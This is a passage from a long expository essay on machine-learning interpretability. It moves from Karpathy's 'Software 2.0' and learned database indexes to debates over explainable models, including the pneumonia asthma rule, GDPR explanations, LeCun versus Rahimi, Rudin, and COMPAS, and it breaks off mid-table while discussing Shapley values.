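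Karpathy revised the essay, and his blog's feed gives March 2021 as its last update. O'Reilly's *Four short links* (2017), published two days after the essay, quoted a since-removed sentence about "programmers of tomorrow" who do not maintain complex software. An early copy of *Software 2.0* mentions compiling only in passing and includes an assurance, also since removed, that Software 2.0 "is not going to replace 1.0". Some critics in 2017 were therefore responding to a version that contained less about the people who edit the data and made more modest claims about replacing ordinary code.

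### The advantages Karpathy claimed

Apart from accuracy, most of the advantages *Software 2.0* lists are practical. A typical network consists almost entirely of two operations, multiplying matrices and replacing negative numbers with zero. Engineers can therefore concentrate on making a few routines fast and correct, or build chips for them. Each pass through the network takes the same amount of arithmetic and memory whatever the input, and cannot fall into an endless loop.

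Hand-written programs often lack this kind of predictability, but it covers only how much computation an answer takes, and a network can still produce a wrong label in the expected time. The guarantee also applies only to a single pass through the network. A chatbot makes a new pass for each word or part of a word it writes, so its running time depends on the length of the reply.

Karpathy also wrote that an engineer could remove half of a network's channels (the parallel outputs of each layer), retrain it, and get a program that ran exactly twice as fast and worked a bit worse. "Exactly" was too strong. The arithmetic in a convolutional layer grows with the number of input channels times the number of output channels, so halving both cuts it to about a quarter. Still, few hand-written programs make it this easy to trade accuracy for speed.

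Joint training is the advantage that matters most for human control. Engineers can train two networks that work together as one, so that each adapts to the other. Suppose a warehouse robot has two modules. The first multiplies a sensor reading by 2 to get the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres. The second multiplies that distance by 3 to get a maximum speed in kilometres per hour. After the robot gets better brakes, the second module should multiply by 4 instead.

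For a reading of 1, the speed is 6 and should now be 8, an error of 2. Gradient descent changes each number by a small fraction (here 0.05) of the error times whatever that number multiplies:

first number: 2 + 0.05 × 2 × 3 = 2.3

second number: 3 + 0.05 × 2 × 2 = 3.2

The speed rises to 7.36. After a few more steps, the numbers settle at about 2.43 and 3.29, and the speed is correct. But the first module, which was correct before, now gives a distance of 2.43 metres for an obstacle 2 metres away. An alarm that uses the same distance will go off too late.

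Karpathy was praising the same property that Sculley and colleagues had warned about as entanglement. Both were right, because joint training can find a better combination than separate training, but the values that pass between modules may lose their meaning. Norvig's way of finding a bug depends on those values keeping their meaning. An engineer can prevent the loss by holding the first number fixed, if she has decided beforehand that it must still represent the distance.

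### Learned indexes, a test outside AI

Karpathy's example from outside AI was the database. He cited *The Case for Learned Index Structures*, by Kraska, Beutel and colleagues, which came out in December 2017, so he must have added the citation after the essay first appeared.

An index tells a database where to find a record. The most common kind, the B-tree, leads a search through a series of branching pages, each of which narrows the range. Kraska and colleagues pointed out that this amounts to predicting a record's position from its key, the value that someone is looking up. For sorted records, the prediction has a simple form:

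position = F(key) × number of records

Here F(key) is the fraction of keys less than or equal to the given key. If a table's keys are a million consecutive numbers starting at 1,000,000, subtracting 1,000,000 from any key gives its position, while a B-tree still searches through its pages. Real keys are less regular, so a model has to learn the shape of F from the data.

Their first attempt, a small neural network running in Google's TensorFlow library, took about 80,000 nanoseconds per lookup, compared with 300 for a B-tree. They then wrote a tool that turned trained models into fast, specialised code, and arranged the models in two stages. The first model picks one of up to 200,000 small models, which then predicts the record's position. After training, they ran every stored key through the models and recorded each small model's worst errors. A lookup searches only within those limits around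 the predicted position, so it always finds a key that is in the table. A bad prediction slows the lookup but does not make it return the wrong record.

The table gives the fastest version of each index they tested.

| Keys | B-tree | Learned index |
|---|---|---|
| Longitudes of map features | 265 ns, 13.11 MB | 82 ns, 1.53 MB |
| Times of requests to a university website | 260 ns, 12.98 MB | 126 ns, 3.05 MB |
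| Artificial numbers, very unevenly spread | 263 ns, 12.46 MB | 146 ns, 3.05 MB |
| Text identifiers of documents at Google | 1,247 ns, 13.11 MB | 1,155 ns, 1.22 MB |

Karpathy quoted a gain of "up to 70% in speed", which matches the map data, where lookups took 69% less time, but on text the gain was only 7%. He also wrote that a neural network had replaced core parts of a database, but in the tests on numbers, straight-line formulas worked best in the second stage. Kraska and colleagues also said they did not want to replace traditional indexes completely.

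Database researchers replied within weeks. In *The Case for B-Tree Index Structures* (2017), on the Database Architects blog, Thomas Neumann changed a B-tree so that it estimates a position by drawing a straight line between neighbouring entries. On the artificial numbers it took 156 nanoseconds, about the same as the learned index, though he warned that he had used a different machine. Kraska and his co-authors replied in the comments that they had tried a similar design and found it about half as fast as their best learned index.

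Stanford DAWN's *Don't Throw Out Your Algorithms Book Just Yet* (2018) examined hash tables, which scatter keys across numbered slots. Kraska and colleagues had trained a model to spread the keys more evenly, so that fewer slots stayed empty. The Stanford researchers used cuckoo hashing, an existing method that gives each key two possible places and puts it in the emptier one. Compared with the learned version in its most tightly packed form, cuckoo hashing took nearly half the time and left 1% of slots empty rather than 5 to 20%. It also needed no training.

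By 2020 the two sides had agreed on a narrower claim. Kraska and Neumann both co-wrote *Benchmarking Learned Indexes* (Marcus, Kipf and colleagues, 2020), which found that learned indexes beat traditional ones when the data is held in memory and doesn't change. *Learned Indexes for a Google-scale Disk-based Database* (Abu-Libdeh, Altınbüken and colleagues, 2020) describes a test of a learned index in Bigtable, Google's large storage system. The researchers arranged the records to match the model's predictions, so the predictions were always right. In a preliminary test on random keys, the average time for a single lookup fell by 36%, mainly because the smaller index required fewer reads from disk. Their model was ordinary linear regression, a weighted sum that a statistician could easily interpret.

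Even so, Vashisth and Kemme (2026) wrote in *A Pragmatic Approach to Learned Indexing in RocksDB* that learned indexes "are not yet used in production systems". They suggested that this was partly because constant updates are hard to handle. RocksDB, a widely used database, keeps new records in a small index in memory and starts a new one whenever it fills up. In their trial this happened about every 0.4 seconds, but a learned index needed three times that long to adapt to the data. They got good results by carrying the old index's structure over to the new one.

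Learned indexes have a poor record as an example of software "eating" hand-written code. The designs that worked best combined a simple learned guess with hand-written code that guaranteed the answer. *Learned Index Structures* (Kraska, 2018) had quoted the Stanford professor Christopher Manning's remark that machine learning "just ate algorithms in one large bite", and O'Reilly's *The road to Software 2.0* had suggested that the algorithms people learn in school might cease to be relevant.

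### 90% and understood, or 99% and not

In a short passage on limitations in *Software 2.0*, Karpathy wrote that large networks work well but "it's very hard to tell how". In many areas, he expected people to have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate model they don't. He also warned that networks can fail silently, for example by picking up biases in their training data, and that adversarial examples showed how strange their failures could be.

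He offered the figures as an illustration and did not take them from an experiment. Over 10,000 cases, the first model makes 1,000 errors and the second makes 100. If every error does the same harm and future cases resemble the test cases, the second is clearly better. In *Feeling unfulfilled pushing 98% accuracy on State Farm*, a discussion on the forum of the fast.ai deep learning course, one practitioner cited Breiman and said he would take the accurate model "every time". He argued that people can learn about an accurate model by experiment, for instance by varying one input and watching how the prediction changes. This is good practice, but it can miss failures that nobody thinks to look for. For example, random noise had caused almost no errors in the networks that Szegedy and colleagues fooled every time.

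The count also doesn't show who the errors affect. Suppose the model recognises speech, and all 100 errors fall on 200 speakers with an unusual voice. The model fails half of that group and still scores 99%. Norvig explained that a well-meaning team could produce such a model if its target is the average over all users, because improving recognition for a group of millions raises the score much more than the same work for a group of thousands. A team can discover the problem without understanding the model by scoring each group separately, but only if somebody has thought of the group first.

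It also matters whether people can tell in advance which cases will go wrong. Suppose the 90% model reads medical scans, and its users understand that it does badly on images from an older machine. That machine produced 1,200 of the 10,000 scans, and they account for 900 of the 1,000 errors. If doctors read those scans themselves and make no mistakes, 100 errors remain, the same as for the 99% model. If the 99% model's errors are spread evenly, giving doctors 1,200 of its scans prevents only about 12 errors. The comparison would change again if the 99% model also produced reliable uncertainty estimates, because doctors could then read the scans with the most uncertain results. Understanding a model is valuable here because it helps people predict failures, but uncertainty estimates can also help them do that.

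In some areas, a readable model may be almost as accurate as a black box. Breiman's forest of decision trees easily beat a single readable tree at recognizing letters, but was barely better on diabetes data. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, later rejected the general assumption that accuracy requires a black box. Karpathy was mostly thinking of images and speech, where the gap in accuracy was large. Yet even there, the alternative was seldom a model that people fully understood. For example, nobody could have read the runner-up in the 2012 ImageNet contest the way they could read a rule for approving loans.

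For some jobs, 99% accuracy is far too low. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor note that ad targeting and fraud detection are useful without perfect accuracy, but that people expect consumer products to behave like software and work every time. A payroll program that was 99% accurate would get 100 of every 10,000 payslips wrong. An employer already has its pay rules in writing, so it has no reason to train a model to learn them from examples.

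### A new name for machine learning?

Karpathy mentioned the phrase "Software 2.0" to Pete Warden a couple of weeks before publishing his essay. Warden, who saw learned models replacing code across Google, went further in a post two days after the essay. He claimed that machine learning could significantly improve almost any data processing system with non-trivial logic. The developer would become a teacher who chooses examples and studies the results, and users who knew the subject well could do much of this work themselves. He predicted that within ten years most software jobs would not involve programming.

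Warden also answered worries about control, writing that in many large systems no one person understands what the whole is doing anyway, "so there's no real loss in debuggability or control". Weizenbaum had made the same observation 45 years earlier but treated it as a reason for alarm. Warden was right that hand-written systems often outgrow any one person's understanding, but his conclusion does not follow. Nobody needs to understand all of Google Search to correct an off-by-one error in one formula. Replacing the whole system with a single network takes away that possibility.

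Readers raised more practical objections. One commenter on Warden's post wanted to use machine learning but had no training data and would not start collecting any until the product was in use. On the technology site Slashdot, a reader of the post asked for concrete examples. When others offered Google Translate, someone replied that the question was about everyday programs such as accounting software.

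In *Data ex machina*, Vicki Boykis, who had worked as a data analyst, objected that somebody still had to collect and clean the data, choose the inputs and judge the results. She counted six steps in making a neural network and thought a computer could take over only two, designing the network and training it. She was a little unfair to Karpathy, who never claimed that computers would collect their own data. Her stronger objection concerned trust. She wrote that the best way to understand software is to see how it is written and have access to the source code, so that one can change it. She asked what happens when a network fails to recognise a traffic light and nobody understands why. She also pointed out that Karpathy made his students write the training procedure from scratch to stop them from treating it as magic.

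Other critics thought he had only renamed machine learning. Analytics India Magazine's *Does Deep Learning Represent A New Paradigm In Software Development?* reported that some practitioners dismissed the term as "another marketing buzzword". They said that simpler methods often did well enough and were easier to interpret, and that the essay ignored much of the work of maintaining software. In a 2017 reply, reproduced in cs-giung's *Neural networks are Software 2.0*, Dogan Ulus compared the essay to earlier hopes of basing all of mathematics on logic, or all reliable software on formal proof, which failed as universal solutions but left many useful methods. He expected neural networks to do the same, and advised engineers to design them to work alongside ordinary programs.

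Researchers in the field described a related idea that put more emphasis on what people design. In January 2018 the psychologist Gary Marcus published a critique of deep learning that listed its lack of transparency among ten problems. Synced's *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) quotes a reply from the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who called deep learning "essentially a new style of programming — differentiable programming". A program is differentiable if small changes to its numbers change its output smoothly, so engineers can use calculus to work out how to improve each number. Dietterich said researchers were still working out the reusable parts of this style, such as convolution and memory units. Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, agreed. In this account the engineer still chooses and combines the parts of a program, and training sets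 the numbers.

Much of the world's software did not change in the way Warden expected. In *Is fast.ai in a grand movement of revolution?*, a forum thread that began a week after the essay, one reader pointed to drivers and network protocols, the "low level plumbing" of computing. Nearly eight years later, Trencseni (2025) wrote in *Karpathy* that operating system kernels, browsers, games and most business logic still ran on conventional code, but that language models now helped to write nearly all of it. Warden may prove right that programmers will write less code by hand, but most programs have stayed in a form that people can open and edit.

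### Repair without a faulty line

Karpathy's comparison of training to compiling gets several things right. Engineers rarely repair an ordinary program by editing its binary, or a network by editing its weights. They change something earlier in the process and run it again. The comparison also shows why datasets need the same care as code. A team that keeps old versions of its code but not of its data cannot rebuild last year's model. In *Software 2.0* Karpathy asked who would build the tools for this work, such as a GitHub for datasets or an editor that flags images with suspicious labels.

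But a programming language has rules that fix what each line of source code means, and a compiler must follow every line. A dataset gives the right outputs only for its own examples, and many different networks can fit those examples, as Breiman had found. Training may also produce a network that gets some of them wrong if that lowers the average error. In the abstract for a later talk, Tenstorrent's *Andrej Karpathy on Building the Software 2.0 Stack*, Karpathy wrote that datasets "indirectly influence the code", which is more accurate than calling them the source code.

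The difference matters most when a program fails. Karpathy wrote that when a network fails on rare cases, engineers add more labelled examples instead of writing code to fix them. Norvig showed a photo-captioning program that had described a horse in purple pyjamas as "a couple of giraffes". He guessed that the pattern on the pyjamas looked like a giraffe's coat, but he could not explain why the caption mentioned two animals. An engineer might add photographs of horses in clothes, of patterned cloth, or of animals standing alone. Each choice depends on a different guess about the cause, and she has to retrain the network to find out whether it helps.

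This kind of repair can work even if the engineer never finds the cause, and it may also correct the captions of similar photographs that nobody has collected. But it can change other answers too. Suppose the retrained network makes 95 errors on 10,000 test photographs, down from 100. It may have corrected 30 old mistakes and made 25 new ones, which she will miss if she looks only at the total. The programmer who lowered the bank's income limit knew before she ran the program which applicants the change would affect, but the engineer has to compare the old and new captions one by one, and she can do that only for photographs she already has.

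## The dispute over whether a working model must be understood, 2015 to 2019

An engineer can see which captions are wrong by comparing old and new ones, but in a medical project of the 1990s, the most accurate model probably had a fault that comparison with the records would not reveal, because the records contained the same pattern. Rich Caruana of Microsoft, who had worked on that model, described the case again in 2015, and it became a standard argument for understanding a model before using it.

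### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) described a project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Hospitals could then admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and, for those patients, safer. The researchers compared models by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one set of records, a neural network scored 0.86. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs much as the bank's loan formula does and turns the total into a probability, scored 0.77.

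Another program on the project learned if-then rules from the records. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but when the researchers asked them about the rule, they thought it was probably true of the data, because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) added that people with asthma probably notice trouble breathing and seek help sooner. Early, intensive treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital used the rule to send them home, they would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

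The team was confident that the neural network had learned the same pattern, though nobody could read the network to check. Ordinary testing would not have caught the problem, because researchers test such a model on patients kept out of the training data, and those patients had received the same intensive care. A prediction of low risk for someone with asthma would therefore count as correct. To test whether patients with asthma could safely be sent home, doctors would have had to send some of them home.

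The researchers knew several ways to fix the asthma problem in the network, such as removing asthma from its inputs. They rejected the network because they could not tell what else needed fixing. Pregnant women, for example, might also get prompt care and so look low-risk in the records. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had the same fault, a negative weight on asthma, but anyone could see that weight and change it to zero or a positive number. They were choosing a model for a planned clinical trial, so this does not show that hospitals went on to use logistic regression to decide admissions.

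Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the data sets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. They used a generalized additive model, which gives each input its own curve instead of a single weight:

risk score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + f(temperature) + … + terms for a few pairs of inputs

probability of death = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−risk score))

The starting score of −2.197 corresponds to a 10% chance of death. Being under 50 lowers the score by 0.27, and being 86 raises it by 0.35. If a patient's other terms cancel out, the risk is 7.8% for a patient under 50 and 13.6% for one aged 86. A doctor can look at each curve and redraw any part that seems wrong.

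This readable model scored 0.858 on these records, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest, and Caruana said it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. It had learned the asthma pattern too, and it treated chest pain and heart disease as signs of lower risk. The rule-learning program had not found the last two patterns, so someone who read all of its rules would still have missed them.

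Deciding whether such a pattern comes from the disease or the treatment still takes medical knowledge, and Caruana's group could only assume that patients with chest pain had received faster care. Whether to keep the pattern also depends on how the model will be used. An insurer estimating how many patients will survive should keep the asthma term, since patients with asthma do survive more often under usual hospital treatment.

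Larger models are harder to read even in this form. The model for a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, had 4,456 terms. Caruana and colleagues showed only the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. On the other hand, an analyst could probably have found the asthma pattern in the old neural network by varying its inputs one at a time, but might have missed patterns that depend on several inputs together.

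### A research programme and a disputed right

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced a programme called Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in 2016 and ran it until 2021. The agency wanted models that people could understand and that were about as accurate as the ones they replaced. The teams it funded tried to make deep networks learn features that are easier to explain, trained models with a readable structure, or fitted a simpler model to the behaviour of a black box. They also tested the explanations on people. In a 2021 retrospective, former programme manager David Gunning and his colleagues reported that users preferred systems that gave explanations. They also reported that explanations improved people's work only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and that the effort of reading an explanation could make their work worse.

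In Europe this became a legal question. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing credit. It also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The law mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in a recital, a part of the preamble that guides judges but is not binding by itself.

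Lawyers and computer scientists disagreed about how far the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation entitled people to an explanation of automated decisions. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the law would in effect create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that it gave people only a right to learn in general terms how a system works. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision.

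The EU Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract worth about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court ruled that the customer had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach that result. A complicated formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because most people could not understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how different personal data would have changed the result. If a company objects that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

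So the right exists, but only for certain automated decisions, and it does not require a model people can read. The bank in the loan example could tell applicant A that an income just above 31,250 would have been enough. It could find a similar figure for a network with millions of weights by trying different incomes until the decision changed.

### Lipton's several meanings

Caruana wanted to find dangerous patterns before anyone used a model, while the Austrian customer wanted the reason for a single refusal. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) observed that researchers used the word "interpretability" for many such aims, and often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant. Some wanted grounds for trusting a model, some wanted to learn about causes in the world, and others wanted to know whether a model would work in new conditions or treat people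 fairly. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) quotes his conclusion that interpretability "refers to more than one concept".

Lipton also distinguished three ways a model can be transparent. A person may be able to work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. Each input, weight and step may have its own meaning. Or people may understand the training procedure, for instance because they can prove it always arrives at the same answer. The bank's loan formula is transparent in the first two ways. Caruana's readmission model has meaningful parts, but no doctor could work through all 4,456 of them for each patient.

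In post-hoc explanation, a separate method explains the model's answer after the model has given it. Lipton noted that people are interpretable mostly in this sense, since they explain their decisions without access to what their brains did. He warned that such explanations can be plausible but misleading.

### Alchemy and the steam engine

Researchers quarreled publicly over the transparency of the training procedure in December 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht of Berkeley had won an award for a paper from ten years earlier, and Rahimi gave the acceptance speech. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) recounts that he said machine learning had become "alchemy", a growing collection of tricks that work well in practice but that people understand very poorly. He acknowledged that alchemists had made real discoveries, but he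 did not want health care and public debate to depend on methods like theirs.

Within days, Yann LeCun replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling Rahimi's comparison insulting and wrong. He wrote that engineering has almost always come before theory. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. Theorists, he argued, have little reason to study something complicated until it proves useful. He also thought Rahimi's attitude was dangerous, because researchers had already abandoned neural networks that worked for more than ten years in favour of methods with mathematical guarantees. He compared this to looking for lost car keys under a street light when you know you dropped them somewhere else. LeCun said that if Rahimi was unhappy with the theory, he should work on it.

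In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi partly agreed. He said that "alchemical approaches are important" because they speed up the work, and that more mathematics for its own sake would not help. His complaint was about teaching, because newcomers saw experts handle whole models by intuition. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that would let others learn what the experts knew. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), the speakers wrote that rigour meant better experiments first of all, and that they did not want the field to slow down.

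The addendum also corrected one of the speech's examples, in which training had failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague had found that the new rounding changed a setting in Adam, a popular version of gradient descent, from its normal 0.999 to 1, which made the program divide by zero. This was an ordinary bug in hand-written code that someone could trace to a faulty line. Other examples remained puzzling, including cases where adding the same numbers in a different order led training to a very different network.

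The following year, according to *Google AI Expert*, Rahimi and several colleagues proposed that researchers remove the parts of a new method one at a time to see which matter, and run basic sanity checks on the results. Krizhevsky and his co-authors had done a little of this in 2012, when they removed layers from the Toronto network.

Understanding how training works is different from understanding a particular trained model, and someone can have either without the other. Statisticians understand the training of a logistic regression very well, and under ordinary conditions they can prove that it has a single best solution. Yet in the solution fitted to the pneumonia records, having asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk. James Watt, conversely, had no thermodynamics, but he could open his steam engine and see which valve was stuck. Many people nevertheless took the dispute to be about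 black boxes. Synced (2017), for example, reported it together with the worry that nobody can see inside a neural network.

LeCun's historical examples support building things before there is a theory of them. They give less support to using a machine whose parts nobody can inspect, because the engineers in most of them could take their machines apart. Even if researchers had run every experiment Rahimi asked for, the hospitals would still have needed someone to check the weight the model gave to asthma.

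### The debate of 7 December 2017

Later that week LeCun took part in a debate about trained models, on whether interpretability is necessary for machine learning. Caruana and Patrice Simard of Microsoft argued that it is, and LeCun and Kilian Weinberger of Cornell argued that it is not. Caruana and Simard were also among the organisers of the symposium that included the debate, along with Wilson, Yosinski and colleagues (2017, *Interpretable Machine Learning*).

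The debate is poorly documented in writing. NIPS's *Debate with Yann LeCunn, Patrice Simard, and Rich Caruana* (2017) leaves out Weinberger and does not identify the sides, and the symposium's proceedings list only papers. *My NIPS write up*, by an attendee, links to a video of the debate.

According to one viewer's summary of the video, LeCun mainly argued that testing is what matters in the end. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and new drugs go through trials in stages, starting with animals. Caruana answered with the pneumonia case, arguing that some faults in the testing show up only when people can read the model. LeCun conceded that testers have to be careful.

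The comparison with drugs helps LeCun less than it seems. A drug trial assigns the treatment at random, so the patients who get it are otherwise like the patients who don't. In the pneumonia data, doctors had deliberately given some patients more care, so a high score on that data is much weaker evidence than a successful trial. A randomised trial of the neural network might well have revealed the asthma problem, but only after some patients had come to harm. Reading a list of rules revealed it with little effort and no risk to patients. LeCun's argument does justify using an opaque model that has passed a proper trial, as long as hospitals use it for the same purpose and on similar patients.

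Writers on medical ethics have continued the argument. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) calls the drug analogy misguided, because doctors' willingness to use drugs they cannot explain does not make that ignorance desirable. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the analogy for curing people, but argues that medicine also involves relations between persons, and that respect for patients requires reasons they can follow and evaluate. Better test results cannot answer that objection, because it does not depend on how often the model is right.

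### "People can't explain themselves either"

Peter Norvig had made a different case against explanation in a talk in Sydney on 22 June 2017. According to Computerworld's *Google's research chief questions value of 'Explainable AI'*, he said that people make a decision first and then, when asked, produce an explanation that "may not be the true explanation". He said engineers might end up doing the same with machines, by training one system to answer and another to explain the answer.

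Psychologists had good evidence for this view of people. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. None mentioned its position as a reason, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

Norvig's alternative was to check many decisions at once. If a bank tells an applicant that she had too little collateral, she cannot tell whether that is true or whether the bank refused her because of her skin colour. But if the bank refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants from one group and 150 of 1,000 from another with similar incomes and debts, the totals show a problem that no single refusal letter could. This is a strong argument for auditing results, whether the decisions come from models or human loan officers. However, auditing works only if somebody records each applicant's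 group, and it would not have helped with the pneumonia model, whose results looked right.

Geoffrey Hinton, who had supervised the Toronto network and also worked at Google, went further in a December 2018 interview with Wired, saying it would be "a complete disaster" if regulators insisted that companies explain how their AI systems work. He argued that people who hire someone rely partly on gut feeling, and that asking them for reasons forces them to make up a story. A network that recognises pedestrians, he said, holds its knowledge in perhaps a billion numbers, and if simple rules could do the job, programmers would have written them long ago. He thought regulators should judge such systems by experiment, such as testing whether they are biased or kill fewer people than human drivers do.

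Hinton later turned this into a puzzle, which *All Boxes Are Black* (2020) quotes. A cancer patient must choose between a black-box AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate, and the puzzle is whether the AI surgeon should be illegal. Most people would want the extra ten cures in every hundred patients, but the puzzle assumes that everyone already knows the cure rate and that it holds for the patient in question. The pneumonia team's model also had an excellent score on past patients, but the team doubted whether that score would hold once hospitals acted on the predictions.

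Norvig and Hinton were right that people often invent their reasons, but a machine's explanation need not be equally unreliable. MYCIN could print the rules it had actually applied, which no doctor can do for her own brain. The comparison with people is a reason to distrust an explainer trained separately from the model, but it has little bearing on models whose calculations someone can read.

Explanations also had uses besides checking for bias. David Ferrucci, who had led IBM's Watson project, told Axios (*The battle behind making machines more human-like*, 2017) that he needed an explanation so that he could "critique it" before basing a decision on it. The statistician Peng, in *The Machines Learn But We Don't* (2017), found Norvig's remark about people reasonable, but his title describes the drawback of a model that gives only answers, which is that its users don't learn.

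### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Cynthia Rudin, of Duke University, agreed with the sceptics that after-the-fact explanations are unreliable, but drew the opposite conclusion. In a 2019 article she argued that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop trying to explain black-box models and instead use inherently interpretable ones, which are simple enough for a person to follow directly.

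Her main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is a trade secret. Rudin and her collaborators had written a program that searches for the best short list of rules, and on records from Broward County, Florida, it produced the following list, which *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* also cites as an accurate readable model:

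- If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was about as accurate as COMPAS. Rudin concluded that people too readily assume the trade-off between accuracy and understanding that Karpathy had described. When inputs have clear meanings, such as age or number of offences, she had usually found little difference in accuracy between simple and complex models once the data were well prepared. She also had a theoretical reason to expect this, because Breiman had shown that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and if there are enough of them, at least one is likely to be simple.

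Her objection to post-hoc explanation was partly logical. An explanation that matched the black box in every case could replace it. One that matches in 90% of cases is wrong about one decision in ten, and the user does not know which. Even when an explanation matches the model's decision, it may rely on different inputs from the ones the model used.

Rudin thought this had happened in the most famous study of COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted its own formula to COMPAS scores, found that race had a significant weight, and concluded that the scores were biased after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replied that the COMPAS score probably follows a curve with age, which ProPublica's formula could not fit. Black defendants in the data were younger on average, so a formula that gets age wrong may attribute the effect of age to race. Breiman had made the same complaint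 about the statistician who fitted a weighted sum to faculty salaries.

ProPublica had also audited COMPAS's outputs, however, as Norvig recommended, and that audit does not depend on any explanation of the model. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The company behind COMPAS answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups' overall rates of rearrest differ. An audit can establish these numbers, but people still have to decide which of them a fair system should equalise.

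Critics found several weaknesses in the recidivism example. The company said in 2018 that its risk score uses only six inputs, not the 137 often cited, so COMPAS may have been more secret than complicated. Crime is also hard for any method to predict. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid showed in 2018 that a formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, did about as well as COMPAS, with roughly two predictions in three correct. A simple model can match a complicated one when neither is very good. Images are a harder case for Rudin. Her group built a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of its training photographs. It was almost as accurate as ordinary networks, but it still measures similarity with a learned calculation that nobody can read.

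People may also dislike a rule that they can read. Rudin's list predicts an arrest for a 19-year-old man with no record and none for a 25-year-old with three offences. A judge may think this unjust, and a defence lawyer can argue against it in court, which she cannot do with a secret score.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) accepts the critics' point that these explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, but argues that they can still help doctors predict its behaviour, make fewer mistakes when working with it, and justify their decisions. Rudin's dilemma also leaves out explanations that cover only a single case. The bank can tell applicant A exactly what income would have been enough without reproducing the rest of the formula. That is useful to A, but an explanation like this would not have told the pneumonia team what else their network had learned, and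 Rudin's advice is much stronger for that purpose.

### Later views

The main figures' views changed less than the technology did, though Norvig shifted his emphasis. In *We Are Seduced by Our Low-Dimensional Metaphors*, on the AI Podcast, he said he wanted explanations, preferably as a conversation in which he could ask what would have changed the result, but he still considered them one tool alongside testing. He also said that adversarial images had changed how he thought about progress in image recognition.

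Caruana's advice became blunter. The 2015 paper had called the use of unreadable models in health care "problematic", and by 2018 he was giving a talk titled *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black-Box Models*. LeCun kept to his position. In a later discussion of medicine, reported in Nabla's *AI in Healthcare*, he said that if everything were explainable, people could become doctors just by reading books, but that real expertise comes from training and practice.

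Hinton left Google in May 2023. Prakash (2023) reported in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* that Hinton said he regretted his life's work because it is hard to stop "bad actors" from misusing AI. His view of AI's dangers had changed, but this did not settle his earlier claim that regulators should test these systems instead of asking for explanations.

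## What practitioners said they needed from interpretability, 2018 to 2021

LeCun, Hinton, Norvig and Rudin argued about what people ought to want from a learned model, but few researchers had asked the people who built such models for banks, hospitals and factories what they wanted. In *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018) noted that only a few designers of explanation methods had considered how much their users knew, and that none had measured how long people took to understand an explanation. Over the next three years, several groups interviewed practitioners, and one watched them at work.

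### Explanations mostly for engineers

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) reported on interviews with about 50 people at about 30 organisations. Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation tools, led the interviews with around 20 data scientists who did not yet use such tools. The other 30 or so people described how their organisations used explanations. About a third of them were executives, half were research scientists or engineers, and the rest were professors who had advised companies. Most of these organisations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that studies good practice in the field.

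The most common explanation was a set of scores for how much each input had contributed to a decision, and the most common scores were Shapley values. The idea comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings fairly among the players. For a weighted sum such as the bank's loan formula, the calculation is short:

Shapley value = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

Suppose the average applicant earns 40,000, owes 20% of income and has missed 0.5 payments. The formula gives this applicant a score of 0.60, compared with −0.26 for applicant A.

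| | Average | Applicant A | Weight | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
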